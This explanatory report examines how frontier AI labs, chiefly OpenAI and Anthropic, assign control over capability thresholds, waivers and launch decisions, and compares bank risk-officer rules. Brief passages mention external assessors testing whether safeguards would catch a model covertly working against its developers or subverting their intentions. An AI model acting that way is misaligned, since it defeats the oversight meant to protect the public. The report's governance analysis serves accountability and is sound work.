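# Separating those who set risk limits from the teams measured against them in AI labs

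## What it means to separate limit-setters from the teams they limit

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish limits on how dangerous a model may become before they must add protections, delay it or stop work on it. Separating limit-setters from the teams they limit means giving control of those limits to people other than those who build and launch the models. Banks have used similar arrangements for decades. In AI, the same company usually builds the model, sets the limit and decides whether the model has exceeded it.

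OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did all of this with a model named Astra in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the two danger levels in its rules. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level.

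The decision may still have been right. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened protections, and it gave its own product the more alarming label. But in its September 1 announcement, the company used "we" for every judgement and did not identify who inside it made them. Outsiders have to trust that the people who wanted the launch did not also set the conditions for it.

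### Limits, limit-setters and measured teams

A risk limit is a level of risk, or of some measurable stand-in for risk, that an organisation says it will not exceed without a specified response. Older industries often state theirs as probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues could find no AI company with a clear limit of this sort.

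AI labs mostly use capability thresholds, which are risk limits stated as something a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

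Koessler and colleagues recommend setting capability thresholds by deciding how much risk is acceptable and working out which capability would push risk above that level, then testing models for that capability. They prefer this to testing risk directly because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. The drawback is that a capability threshold depends on a judgement about acceptable risk that nobody may have written down.

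The limit-setter is the person or body that sets a risk limit and decides what it means in disputed cases. The measured team is everyone whose model, launch or research the limit allows or stops. It includes the researcher who trained the model as well as any product manager who has promised a launch date.

A lab's safety framework is a published document that sets out its capability thresholds, safeguards and decision-makers. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve address accountability, but METR counts any intention to have insiders or outsiders oversee how the company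 carries out its framework. A lab can meet that description without taking any decisions away from the people who build the model. Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

Banks and many other large firms usually divide risk work using the three lines model. The first line consists of those who make and sell the products, and they also manage the resulting risks from day to day. The second line, risk and compliance staff, helps, monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal auditors, checks both groups and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how the model would apply to an AI company. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, a risk team under a chief risk officer (together with lawyers and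 compliance staff) the second, and an internal audit team the third. At the time, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller research labs seemed to have adopted the model. It was common elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it, though the survey left out people who did not know the model.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defense model reduces risk. Firms that used it still had scandals and crises, but he considers this weak evidence against the model because those firms may have applied it badly. The model also doesn't settle who owns a limit. Both the product teams and the risk staff belong to management, and Schuett places a legal team in the second line only if it supports others and has no decision power. A company could staff all three lines well and still let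 its research leads choose the threshold, even if the risk staff objected and the auditors recorded the objection.

### What the measured team may and may not do

Separation closes that gap by letting the measured team give input on a limit but not set it, interpret it or exempt itself from it.

Builders can inform decisions about limits but cannot make them. They can report test results, explain why a test overstates what a model can do, propose better wording, describe the consequences of a delay, and argue that a threshold is out of date.

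Deciding a limit means choosing its wording or number, and it includes changing them later. In August 2026, while OpenAI was assessing Astra against its framework, it was also rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There can be good reasons to rewrite a framework at such a moment, and OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Even so, if the team being measured also writes the limit, it can change the limit to fit its model.

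Interpreting thresholds matters just as much, because labs write them in ordinary language. The expert tests OpenAI described for Astra covered a browser and an operating system, and the company added benchmark results on known flaws. Somebody had to decide whether this evidence showed an ability against "many" systems or met the alternative condition. OpenAI took the cautious reading, but a team under pressure to ship could have reasonably defended the other one. OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which its framework requires before release. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't state what probability of harm would be low enough, so the company had to use its judgement, and it decided in favour of the launch.

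A waiver is permission to proceed in one case without meeting a limit or completing a required step. A team that grants its own waiver excuses itself from the limit. An override, in which a superior decides to proceed against the limit-setter's advice or finding, has much the same effect if that superior also answers for the launch date. The separation is nominal when the two roles are separate on paper but the measured team or its superiors in effect decide the limit. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result, so the separation depends heavily on what leadership stands to gain.

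Several familiar controls resemble this separation but don't change who controls the limit. Separation of duties, for example, requires two people for one act, as when a bank requires two signatures on a large payment. Both signatories can be on the launch team and share its bonus, and neither needs any say over the limit.

Independent evaluators change who measures risk, but the company can still decide for itself how much risk is too much. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to take in assessors from four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, and will publish two reports. Safety researchers complained that the assessors could speak freely only with pre-approved employees and could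 not read internal messages, Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those complaints concern how well the assessors can measure risk, and even unlimited access would leave OpenAI setting its own limits.

A board supervises management in general, from strategy to the choice of chief executive. Schuett points out that outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on information from the executives they supervise. Directors who review a launch after management has approved it are overseeing a decision. They become limit-setters only if they set the threshold themselves or decide how to interpret it.

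### The conflict of interest in numbers

The case for separation is based on what each person gains and loses from a launch. A small calculation with invented figures illustrates the conflict.

Suppose a launch brings $1 billion in benefits and an accident would cost $100 billion, counting costs to everyone. If the probability of an accident is *p*, the launch is worth 1 − 100*p* billion dollars on average, which is positive if *p* is below 1%.

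The manager who runs the launch personally gains $100,000 if it goes ahead and loses $500,000 if an accident follows. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average outcome, she approves whenever 100,000 − 500,000*p* is above zero, which is true for any accident risk *p* below 20%. At a 10% risk, she expects to gain $50,000, while everyone together expects to lose $9 billion.

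Suppose the decision instead belongs to a limit-setter who gains nothing from the launch and loses the same $500,000 after an accident. If the chance of an accident is *p*, her average result is −$500,000*p*, which is negative for any risk above zero. She therefore refuses a launch with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, even though it would be worth $900 million on average.

| Whose gains and losses | Gain from launch | Loss after an accident | Break-even probability |
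|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected, together | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| Manager of the measured team | $100,000 | $500,000 | 20% |
| Limit-setter with no stake in the launch | $0 | $500,000 | 0% |

The break-even probability is the gain divided by the loss. To lower the manager's break-even probability to 1%, the company would have to take $10 million from her after an accident, which few employees could pay.

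Separation therefore replaces one bias with another. For a single launch, the limit-setter's bias seems less costly, because her worst mistake forgoes almost $1 billion while the manager's worst mistake costs almost $19 billion on average. Over many launches, the comparison can reverse. If ninety-nine launches carry a 0.1% risk and one carries a 15% risk, a manager who approves all hundred produces about $75 billion of net benefit on average, and a limit-setter who refuses them all produces none. Someone who stopped only the dangerous launch would produce about $89 billion. Real managers and limit-setters are less extreme. Managers care about more than their bonus, and a limit-setter who blocked every launch would probably not keep the post for long.

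So someone must still weigh benefit against risk. Koessler and colleagues break the task into three questions: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about each of these. They see an advantage in answering these questions before considering a particular model, since a limit fixed in advance leaves less room for motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. They also warn that such a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. Because the estimates are so poor, they recommend that risk thresholds guide a launch decision but not determine it. That leaves some discretion at launch, so it matters who makes the decision.

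OpenAI used that discretion in late September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said anything to do with safety involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company can evidently decline a launch it has a lot to gain from, at least while it is under heavy public scrutiny, as OpenAI then was. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision but objected to OpenAI making it, arguing that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk to society.

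### The objection from expertise

The main objection to separation is that the people who build a system know it best. Schuett sees it as an advantage of the three lines model that those closest to a risk are responsible for managing it. He also reports the criticisms that, when control moves further away, risk staff often lack the skill to challenge the people who take the risks, and may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. A limit-setter who misreads a test can stop a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

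The objection is strong on technical questions. One is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Others are whether a score reflects real ability and whether a safeguard will hold against a determined attacker. Builders know things about these questions that nobody else does, and a limit-setter who shuts them out will do worse. But biologists are the right people to judge what it takes to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI had specialists in the field develop its tests on that subject.

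The objection is weak when the question is how much residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, the public should bear. People can know how a model works without knowing what chance of a thousand deaths is tolerable. That knowledge also doesn't justify letting a team grant its own waivers. It is good evidence for a waiver request, but someone outside the team can consider it.

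Interpretation is the hard case because it mixes the technical question with the question of how much risk is tolerable. Whether success against one browser and one operating system shows an ability against "many" systems depends partly on how similar such systems are, which engineers can judge. It also depends on how much doubt to allow before calling a model dangerous, and engineers have no special authority on that question. A limit-setter without its own technical staff will struggle to separate the two questions and will tend to accept the measured team's answer to both.

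## Mapping who controls each decision about a limit at the AI labs

Several people work on a risk limit between its first draft and the launch it constrains. A company can give most of that work to independent staff and still leave the measured team in control if that team keeps the decision that determines the others. One way to check for this is to list who makes each decision about a single limit.

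### Eight questions about each limit

1. Who proposes the limit? Whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else argues about.
2. Who approves it?
3. Who measures the model against it? This includes the people who design the tests, run them and write up the results.
4. Who interprets the result when the wording of the limit could support two answers?
5. Who accepts the residual risk once the safeguards are in place?
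6. Who grants waivers? If the company has no rule on waivers, look for someone who can decide alone, because that person can grant one without calling it a waiver.
7. Who changes the text?
8. Who appoints and removes the people in the other seven answers?

Each answer should be a specific post rather than "we", with the holder's name if the company gives it. It also helps to record the exact verb, because "review", "recommend", "oversee" and "approve" imply very different amounts of power.

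Next to each answer, the map should also record what happens if that person does nothing. If a board's directors never meet, a launch that needs their approval waits, while a launch they can only reverse goes ahead. An organisation chart can hide this difference by making the two kinds of board look equally powerful.

The next step is to record what else each person runs and who their boss is. Tracing the reporting lines upwards then shows the first superior that the limit-setter and the measured team share. That person can settle any dispute between them. In most companies, it is the chief executive if the lines haven't met lower down.

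Published documents contain answers to many of these questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The same questions apply to Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but the answers below don't cover those companies.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main rules are still those in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was working on a rewrite in August 2026, which may change the details.

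Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI divides the work between a Safety Advisory Group, "OpenAI Leadership" and the board of directors. The framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and sets no conditions on who that delegate may be.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on each model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the rules, describes the members as internal safety leaders. The framework itself describes a cross-functional group of company leaders, which could include people who run research or products. It does not require members to work outside the teams whose models they review.

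To set the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI staff first write a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and base the threshold on it. The framework doesn't identify these staff. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews and approves the threat model. The group also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a particular model. This matters because a model outside the framework needs none of the later steps.

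To measure capabilities, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability. Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report, with any observations that should affect how the group interprets them. The framework doesn't identify who sets the thresholds or writes the report. If the model's own developers do, they can influence how the group interprets the evidence without having a vote. For example, an accurate remark that a test was too easy, placed next to a high score, may be enough to change the group's conclusion.

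The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or testing by outside experts. It bases this decision on its overall judgement of the evidence as well as the scores.

When a model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguards work and assess the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or finds the safeguards insufficient. It must try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible way to avoid needless delay, but it also means that those who set the limit must consider the schedule, which the team measured against it already has a strong incentive to raise.

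All these recommendations go to the chief executive or the delegate, who decides whether to deploy and accepts any residual risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

A rule like this is useful in an emergency because the company can switch off a dangerous model without waiting for an advisory group to meet. But the rule applies equally to a decision to launch. OpenAI could have kept this emergency power and avoided much of the conflict of interest by letting the chief executive act alone only to stop or restrict a model.

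The framework contains no procedure for waivers, but whoever can accept any residual risk and skip the advisory group can make an exception at will without one. An override would probably leave some trace inside the company, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information, and could compare it with what the company did. Outsiders would find this harder, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major deployment but not the group's recommendation.

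The group likewise recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive or the delegate decides whether to make them. This weakens the group's power to approve threat models, because someone else controls the document that contains the thresholds.

The chief executive or the delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can return if the same executive reappoints them. To stay for another year, a member who opposed a launch may need the approval of the person who wanted it. OpenAI says the terms balance experience and fresh perspectives, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't address this problem. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so one appointee can settle what the group recommends. The framework has no rule on removing a member or the chair early.

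Under the framework, only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In 2024, OpenAI said the committee itself could delay a release until the company dealt with its safety concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at that time. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

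Neither account makes the committee's approval a condition of launch. If the committee and the board do nothing, the chief executive's decision stands.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI added a second rulebook in May 2026, mainly to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

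OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harms far below the older Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The new document's highest cybersecurity tier repeats the older framework's Critical threshold almost word for word.

OpenAI promises to deploy a model only if the residual risk is acceptable, and to write down why it is acceptable and what could make that justification fail. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the justification. For details of who decides, OpenAI refers readers to the decision rules in the Preparedness Framework, so the chief executive presumably still has the final say.

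For European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, also oversees these risks. The document gives that board no explicit power to stop a launch.

The rules for amending the document don't give anyone the job of approving an update, even though the heading of the passage includes the words "approval process". The Safety Advisory Group may propose an update, and so may the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel or executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the document needs. The board's safety committee and the Irish board receive material updates "for oversight".

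OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it published guidelines for training new models with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Before starting such a run on an advanced model, companies would have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough to go ahead.

Under the training safety principles OpenAI has proposed, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders would review a training run's safety case, and each could veto the run. The reviewers would include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any accident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged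 a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

This is a stronger design than the Safety Advisory Group. The people who know the system best have to argue for it, but someone else can reject their argument. Giving a research leader a veto doesn't weaken the separation, since a veto can only stop a run. Still, two of the three posts that IT之家 lists belong to research, so the separation depends mostly on the head of safety's veto. How effective that veto is depends on whether the chief executive can overrule it, and on what happens to a head of safety who uses it often.

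The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The day after the cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release was announced, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI was attempting to implement the guidelines. If it succeeds without changing its older rules, any one of several leaders will be able to block a training run, but releasing the finished model will require only the chief executive's agreement.

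By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November 18, describes three stages: research, internal use, and external release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. This improves on a single check before launch, because employees can give a model wide access to company systems long before any customer sees it.

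The post is less clear about who carries out the reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, makes the group responsible for reviewing each deployment within its scope. The difference could be loose wording, or it could reflect the many smaller decisions in a three-stage process. But if the group now reviews only some deployments, whoever selects them has gained a good deal of power.

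It also became less clear in 2026 who does the measuring at OpenAI, where the Preparedness team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. In August, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had broken up the team and moved its senior employees to other teams to handle areas such as cyber and biological threats. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) included OpenAI's response that the team still existed. In *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

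The two accounts disagree about whether the team exists, but for this map the reporting lines matter more than the team's name. If Jain oversees the pay and promotion of the people who test for biological risk, as well as their findings, the testing remains on the safety side of the company. It may not remain there if those people take daily direction from teams that build models, whatever the organisation chart shows.

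The outside assessors that OpenAI agreed to admit in November also contribute measurements. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model that covertly worked against its developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four is responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

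### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic gives more of the formal power to a single official. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8 and is the fourth revision since the start of April. It lists capability thresholds alongside the protections Anthropic plans for itself and the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Crossing a threshold mainly affects what Anthropic must explain and who checks the explanation. It doesn't automatically stop a model, although the company promises delays in some situations that depend on its competitors.

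Anthropic publishes the explanations in Risk Reports every three to six months. Each one covers the dangers of all its publicly deployed models and some of its internal ones, and explains why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

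Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise it. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and proposes changes to it. They also review major contracts, monitor whether the policy has enough resources, and handle reports that the company has broken it.

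OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so OpenAI has no equivalent to Anthropic's officer, who approves Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy appears to require both the chief executive and the officer to approve a Risk Report, which would give the officer a veto, but it does not say what happens if they disagree. An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss would need unusual confidence to block a report by withholding approval.

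Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest example of how much power lies in interpreting a limit. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress reached double its earlier rate, automation had plausibly caused much of the increase, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

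Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If computing power triples in a normal year and better methods make that power three times as effective, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Suppose the measured gain is 100 times. With Anthropic's baseline, that is fast enough. But if the interpreter decides that methods normally improve fourfold, the baseline becomes a twelvefold gain and the doubled rate becomes 12 × 12, or 144 times, so the measured gain falls well short. A seemingly modest disagreement about how much progress a normal year brings has reversed the answer, and under the policy the officer makes such judgement calls.

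The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above these two executives. Anthropic set up the Trust with members who have no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to elect some of the directors. This power gives the Trust some influence over the people who supervise the chief executive, in addition to its powers under the policy.

The board and the Trust ordinarily receive the Risk Report, the internal criticism and the decisions after the two executives have approved them. The board and the Trust must also approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the same danger. The report does not pass if they do not act. If the officer's power to interpret the policy includes deciding whether that argument plays a "major role", the officer helps decide when the board and the Trust get a vote.

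Version 3.2, at the end of April 2026, gave the Trust a separate power to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

Without a request from the Trust, outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each determine that the omissions are serious enough. But the company itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the 100-times example shows how much room it has for interpretation. The Trust's request doesn't depend on that decision, so the company can no longer prevent a review that the Trust wants by interpreting the threshold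 in its own favour.

Reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning in public, but they cannot stop a launch. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so the review will usually come after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review completed before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would at least give them the criticism in time to use it.

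Anthropic's policy has stricter conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers than for the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee with the power to approve deployments. Reviewers, and everyone above them in their own organisation's reporting chain, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there. The policy has no such rule for the officer, which is perhaps unavoidable for someone on the staff.

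The policy has no procedure for waivers either. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy departures, generally in the next Risk Report. A team could therefore depart from a safeguard before explaining why. Anthropic also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but it doesn't say who approves departures.

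Changes to the policy itself need more agreement. The chief executive and the officer propose them, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust, which has no veto over the text. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

Employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, employees must be able to send it to a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on these complaints. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, so the evidence behind a complaint isn't limited to a few executives. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

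### The two companies' answers

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the limit | Staff whom the framework doesn't identify | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approve it | Safety Advisory Group approves the threat model; chief executive or delegate decides on the framework's text | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| Measure against it | Risk-area leads under the head of safety, by OpenAI's account | Internal specialists |
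| Interpret the result | Safety Advisory Group, subject to the chief executive or delegate | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Accept residual risk | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and officer; in some cases also the board and the Trust |
| Grant waivers | No procedure; chief executive or delegate can decide alone | No procedure; company reports noteworthy departures afterwards |
| Change the text | Chief executive or delegate, after a recommendation from the group | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer |
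| Appoint and remove the limit-setter | Chief executive or delegate appoints the group and its chair; no rule on removal | No rule for the officer |

The OpenAI column follows the Preparedness Framework except in the row on measurement. The Frontier Governance Framework gives a different process for changing the text and does not name an approver.

A blank in the map is useful information, because when a company has no rule on who may remove its limit-setter, the power normally falls to that person's manager. Anthropic's officer is "a designated member of staff", so unless some other document protects the post, the chief executive or another senior manager can probably appoint and remove the officer.

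### Where the roles meet in one person

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, combines the roles. Under the Preparedness Framework, he or his delegate chooses the advisers, receives their advice, decides whether to follow it, accepts the remaining risk and controls the text of the limits. He is also responsible for the company's revenue and launches. The board can reverse his decisions, but he can keep control of all eight decisions until a launch.

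Delegation could help if Altman gave the final decision to somebody with no responsibility for launches. That person would avoid the most direct pressure but would still need to keep his confidence. But the framework also allows Altman to choose the executive in charge of the product.

Some roles are also combined below the chief executive. Jain supervises the leads who assess the main areas of risk and, as head of safety, would hold a veto over training runs under the September guidelines. This is less worrying than the chief executive's combination of roles, because both of Jain's jobs are on the same side of the separation. But the same part of the company could run a weak test and mistakenly approve a training run, with nobody in a position to notice.

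Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* calls Amelia Glaese OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, a different combination of roles. In August she defended delaying training runs for as long as they took to meet the new safety requirements. A leader responsible for both fields may be well placed to make researchers wait, but she may also have to choose between a research deadline and a safety objection when both come from her own department. The map would need to show which training runs or reviews she controls, because her title alone doesn't make that clear.

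At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer together propose the rules, judge the risk and approve the deployment. The board must approve new rules and the Trust must approve the outside reviewers, which makes Anthropic's separation stronger on paper than OpenAI's. Those powers matter less for an ordinary launch under existing rules, which the two executives can approve by themselves.

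Much then depends on how independent the officer is of the chief executive and the research teams. The July 2026 policy doesn't name the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. If he still has both jobs, the person who interprets the limits also helps lead the science they constrain. He would bring expertise that few outsiders could match, and a co-founder may find it easier than a junior official to refuse a chief executive. But in a dispute over whether Anthropic's research had crossed the automated research threshold, he would be judging work he was partly responsible for.

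## Giving limit-setters independent powers, staff and pay

An official who interprets a limit but works for the chief executive has only as much independence as the chief executive allows. After the 2008 crisis, financial regulators addressed this problem with rules on who controls a bank's limits, whom that person reports to and who decides their pay. NASA also addressed it after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. AI labs could copy parts of both arrangements, and there is some evidence on how well they work.

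### Who controls a limit in a bank

A bank first sets its risk appetite, the total amount and kinds of risk it is willing to take to pursue its business plan. It then sets risk limits that divide that total among business lines such as trading and lending.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set out who should do what in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer develop the risk appetite together, and the board of directors approves it. The chief risk officer then sets and approves limits for each business line, working with the other two executives, and independently monitors those limits.

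Suppose a board decides that the bank should lose no more than $1 billion in a very bad year, and the three executives allow the trading business $300 million of that. The head of trading manages risk within that limit, must report any breach promptly, and must not interfere with the risk staff. If a breach could push the whole bank past the board's $1 billion limit, the chief risk officer takes it straight to the board and the chief executive. Internal auditors check whether the arrangement works. The head of trading can ask for a higher limit, which the bank can grant without increasing its total risk if it lowers the limit for lending by the same amount.

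The Financial Stability Board also noticed that some boards only "received" the risk appetite statement from managers. Boards that had to approve the statement tended to understand it better.

The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, deals more closely with the risk officer's position in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). Under the current text, in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), the board sets the risk appetite with senior management and the chief risk officer. The officer translates it into limits, which the board must approve, and the risk staff monitor the business against those limits.

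American law is less specific about who writes a limit. A large bank holding company, the parent of one or more banks, must have a chief risk officer who oversees how limits are set and monitored company-wide, according to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires this officer to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

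The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has more detailed guidelines for large ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that each of these banks should have a written framework, based on its risk appetite, that assigns roles to each of the three lines. Business units set their own limits in written policies, but those limits must fit within the risk appetite the board has approved. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, a bank that fails to correct a breach can face a public enforcement order, even though the guidelines are not regulations.

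The OCC has proposed raising the asset threshold for these guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). The agency also asked whether to give banks more flexibility over those roles (Mondaq, *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold for Applying Heightened Standards*). The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) contained no final version of the change as of November 13.

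All these rules protect a limit better from the head of trading than from the chief executive, who helps set it under the Financial Stability Board's principles. This gap is serious for an AI lab, where the chief executive is often the person most committed to a launch. A lab that copied the bank rules exactly would still need to decide what happens when its chief executive and risk officer disagree.

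### Whether strong risk officers make banks safer

The best-known statistical study is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by the finance researchers Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. They scored just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. An experienced risk committee that met often also raised the score.

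The main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks' share returns and returns on equity during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no clear difference, and some were associated with worse results.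 An independent board may therefore do little for safety if the risk officer cannot report to it directly.

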